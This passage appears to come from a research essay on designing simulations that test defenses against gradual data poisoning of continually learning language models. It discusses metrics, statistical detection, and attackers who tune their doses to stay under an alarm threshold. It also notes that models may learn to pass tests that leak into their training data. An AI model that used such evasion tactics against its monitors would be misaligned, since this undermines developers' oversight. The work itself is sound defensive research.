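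Other researchers have dealt with this by closely matching the clean and poisoned training. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), each clean model has the same design, amount of text and training schedule as its poisoned counterpart. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 medical questions with different shares of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan mainly compared these models with one trained only on correct answers, rather than with the original model.

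The clean stream also has to change realistically. If every round were a random sample from one dataset, the model would change little without poison, and a simple alarm would work much better than in a real product. The researchers could add a new programming language partway through, or gradually increase the share of users who write in Spanish. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that learn from experience, similarly switches between variants of a task.

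Some of the benign changes should push the model in the same direction as the attacker, since agents can become less cautious without any attack. A defense that responds to every such change will then have a realistic number of false alarms. The defense must not have access to the clean stream while protecting a poisoned model, because a real developer wouldn't have one.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
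|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of held-out test prompts, with the trigger if there is one, on which the model does what the attacker wants |
| Safety without the trigger | Share of dangerous requests that the model refuses when the trigger is absent |
| Usefulness | Scores on ordinary tasks, and the share of harmless requests that the model answers |
| Rounds until detection | Number of rounds from the first poisoned example to the first alarm after it |
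| False alarms | Alarms per 100 rounds of the clean stream |
| Benign learning lost | On the clean stream, the score on newly taught material without the defense, minus the score with it |

Researchers should test the model on held-out prompts, which appear in no training round, because it could otherwise score highly by memorizing the poisoned examples. If the attack uses a trigger, they should also test phrases that only resemble it, as Souly and colleagues did, to see how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

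A simulation should measure the attack's success directly, because usefulness scores can miss it. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that 10 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced an average attack success rate of 38.8% across 12 models. Poisoned models still scored within one percentage point of the originals on three standard benchmarks.

The choice of score can also reverse a result. When Li and colleagues scored one planner by comparing its routes with those of human drivers, the updated version beat the original in 6 of 12 runs. In simulated driving, it did worse in all 12. They found that a common measure of forgetting did not detect this loss, because it compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group, and on average the damage had already happened by that earlier point. Comparing the final model with a fixed reference model avoids this problem.

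Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical data in which 75% of the answers were harmful, then tested whether it would seek more power or resources than its task required. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. A simulation that tested the model only with reasoning on could miss the poison's effect.

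A simulation should record the attack success rate at the first alarm as well as the number of rounds until detection. An alarm in round 35 is a success if the attack works on 3% of prompts by then, but a failure if it works on 90%. The simulation should also count runs with no alarm, because leaving them out would make a defense that misses most attacks look fast.

### How many test prompts are enough

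Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of dangerous requests, and the test has 500 of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a rate as

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of prompts. Here the standard error is about 0.63 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints includes the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.9 points. If poison raises the failure rate by 0.3 points per round, the change in one round is only a third of a standard error, which is impossible to distinguish from chance.

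The rise is much easier to see against the first checkpoint:

| Rounds of poison | Failure rate | Rise since the first checkpoint | Standard error of the difference | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 3.0 points | 1.2 points | 2.6 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 6.0 points | 1.4 points | 4.4 |

A developer could try to detect the change in a single round with a larger test. Kaplan notes that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. To have the same chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 points, the developer would need about 37,000 prompts per checkpoint. Current tests are far smaller. For example, *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) uses 200 dangerous requests and 250 prompts that test for excessive refusals.

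Other ways to gain precision take fewer resources. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference in their scores on each one, which in one example reduces the variance by a third. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer per question would. Repeating questions is especially worthwhile for the first checkpoint, because any error in its score affects every later comparison.

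However, measurements can be less precise than they appear. Six rewordings of one question don't count as six independent questions, and Miller found that ignoring such groupings can make the calculated standard error three times too small. Kaplan found that measurements of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, ten times the rise per round in this example. Researchers should therefore run the old and new checkpoints on the same server.

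Testing after every round also makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 50 independent tests have a 92% chance of at least one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the new model's answers differ from the baseline's by more than a chosen tolerance. Each batch of answers multiplies the gambler's money by a factor that averages at most 1 if the difference is within the tolerance. The alarm goes off if the total reaches $20. If the difference is within the tolerance, the chance of that happening is at most 5%, no matter how many batches the gambler bets on.

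Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models to varying degrees and tested whether the models had become more toxic. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the smallest changes almost 80% of the time.

They compared one changed model at a time with a baseline, but the same reasoning should apply to a series of checkpoints, so the method could serve as a cross-round defense. It would be weaker against attacks that start late. If the developer allows some change, the gambler tends to lose money while the model behaves normally, and would have to win back those losses before the method could detect an attack.

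### An attacker who knows the defense

The even stream follows a fixed schedule, but a real attacker could adapt the doses to the defense, for example by keeping each push below a cumulative sum's allowance. Zloczower and colleagues point out that defenses often fail when the attack differs slightly from the one in the original evaluation. They cite work on two fine-tuning defenses in which changing only the random seed or the training data overturned the original conclusions.

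Adapting an attack to evade a defense can also weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues tested their audit on 12 models poisoned by an attacker who knew how the audit worked and tried to evade it. The attack success rate fell in all 12, by a median of 56 percentage points. Only two attacks still succeeded at least 60% of the time, and the audit caught both. The test covered one model family and one poison budget, so other attackers may do better. Researchers should report attack success and detection together, because a defense hasn't failed if an attack evades detection by becoming harmless.

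In the simulation, the adaptive attacker could know the defense's rules, choose when to use the 400 examples, and see how each released checkpoint answers questions, as any user could. The researchers should let the attacker practice on separate runs and then score it on new ones, so that the results don't depend on lucky guesses about a particular seed. They should also try 80 rounds of poisoning instead of 40, following a recommendation cited by Zloczower and colleagues to double the length of an attack and check whether it becomes more successful.

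### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for this kind of simulation in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They argue that evaluators should study how a learning system's behavior changes over time instead of testing one frozen version. Ideally, developers would test the system after every change, but they consider this infeasible for systems that update often and differently for each user.

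One proposal is to test a system in environments where it learns over many sessions. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure what the system can do and what it tends to do.

Simulated users would make a poisoning experiment more realistic but harder to interpret. In a product like Cursor's, a poisoned model gives different suggestions, so users respond differently and the next round's data changes. The streams would then no longer share the same benign data. Researchers could start with fixed streams to isolate the effect of the poison, then repeat the most important runs with simulated users to see how much feedback changes the result.

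The recorded histories would also be used to train predictive monitors. Given a system's current state and upcoming inputs, such a monitor would forecast how the system's behavior will change and estimate how uncertain the forecast is. It could also flag inputs that look like deliberate manipulation. This might let a developer stop a slow poisoning attack before it caused measurable harm. These monitors are still mostly a proposal, though the researchers cite one working example, which predicts how a model's behavior changes within a single conversation.

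Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. One is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. If the difference between two copies of a model doubled every round, a gap of 0.01 points would exceed 10 points after ten rounds, and no monitor could forecast that far without extremely precise measurements. The accumulation formula instead assumes that the pull of benign data shrinks any gap between two copies. Running the clean stream with tiny variations would give some indication of which description fits better.

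The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behavior, and which one it settles into may depend on where it starts. A hundred simulated histories could all end safely even if a rare sequence of inputs would lead to harmful behavior. No number of safe runs can rule out this danger, though a single harmful run would prove it exists. Attackers make both problems worse because they can search for the rare sequences. The researchers suggest designing systems that are easier to predict, for example with update rules that bring similar states closer together, or with automatic pauses when forecasts become unreliable.

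Fazl Barez, a coauthor of that paper, makes the case to regulators in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). In one scenario, users of a coding assistant object when it refuses a request, and many have legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, so its original safety report is out of date.

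Barez suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it exceeds the limit, and requiring detailed logs of what it learned. Neither idea is fully developed. A poisoning simulation could help set a numerical drift limit by measuring how far models drift before they become harmful and how far they drift on clean data. Barez also warns that frequent testing can put the tests into the training data, so that a model learns to pass them. The simulation should therefore keep its test conversations out of every later round.

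### Real updates, real attackers and scale

A simulation probably differs most from a real product in its update method. The design above uses ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Composer learns from rewards based on users' behavior. Poison that accumulates under one method might fade under the other. Companies publish few details of systems that learn from users' behavior, so only a developer with access to the real training process could test this properly, perhaps on a private copy of the model with simulated malicious accounts.

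Researchers also have to guess what attackers will do. They can choose a budget of 400 examples, but there is no documented attack to base that number on, and a real attacker might control thousands of accounts or give up after a week. Failing against a modest simulated attacker is good evidence against a defense, but a more patient or better-informed attacker might still defeat a defense that succeeds in the simulation.

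Available computing partly determines the simulation's scale. Ten poisoned examples make up 0.05% of a 20,000-example round, 50 times their share of a million-example round. Using the larger rounds would take about 75,000 processor-hours instead of 1,500. Extrapolating to them is risky because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more. A check that needs less computing would be to repeat the even stream with 2,000 examples per round, ten of them still poisoned. If the attack worked about as well with 2,000 examples as with 20,000, that would suggest that the number matters more, at least in that range. The simulation's sixty rounds also cover only 12.5 days of updates at Cursor's fastest pace, so it could miss an effect that takes a year to appear.
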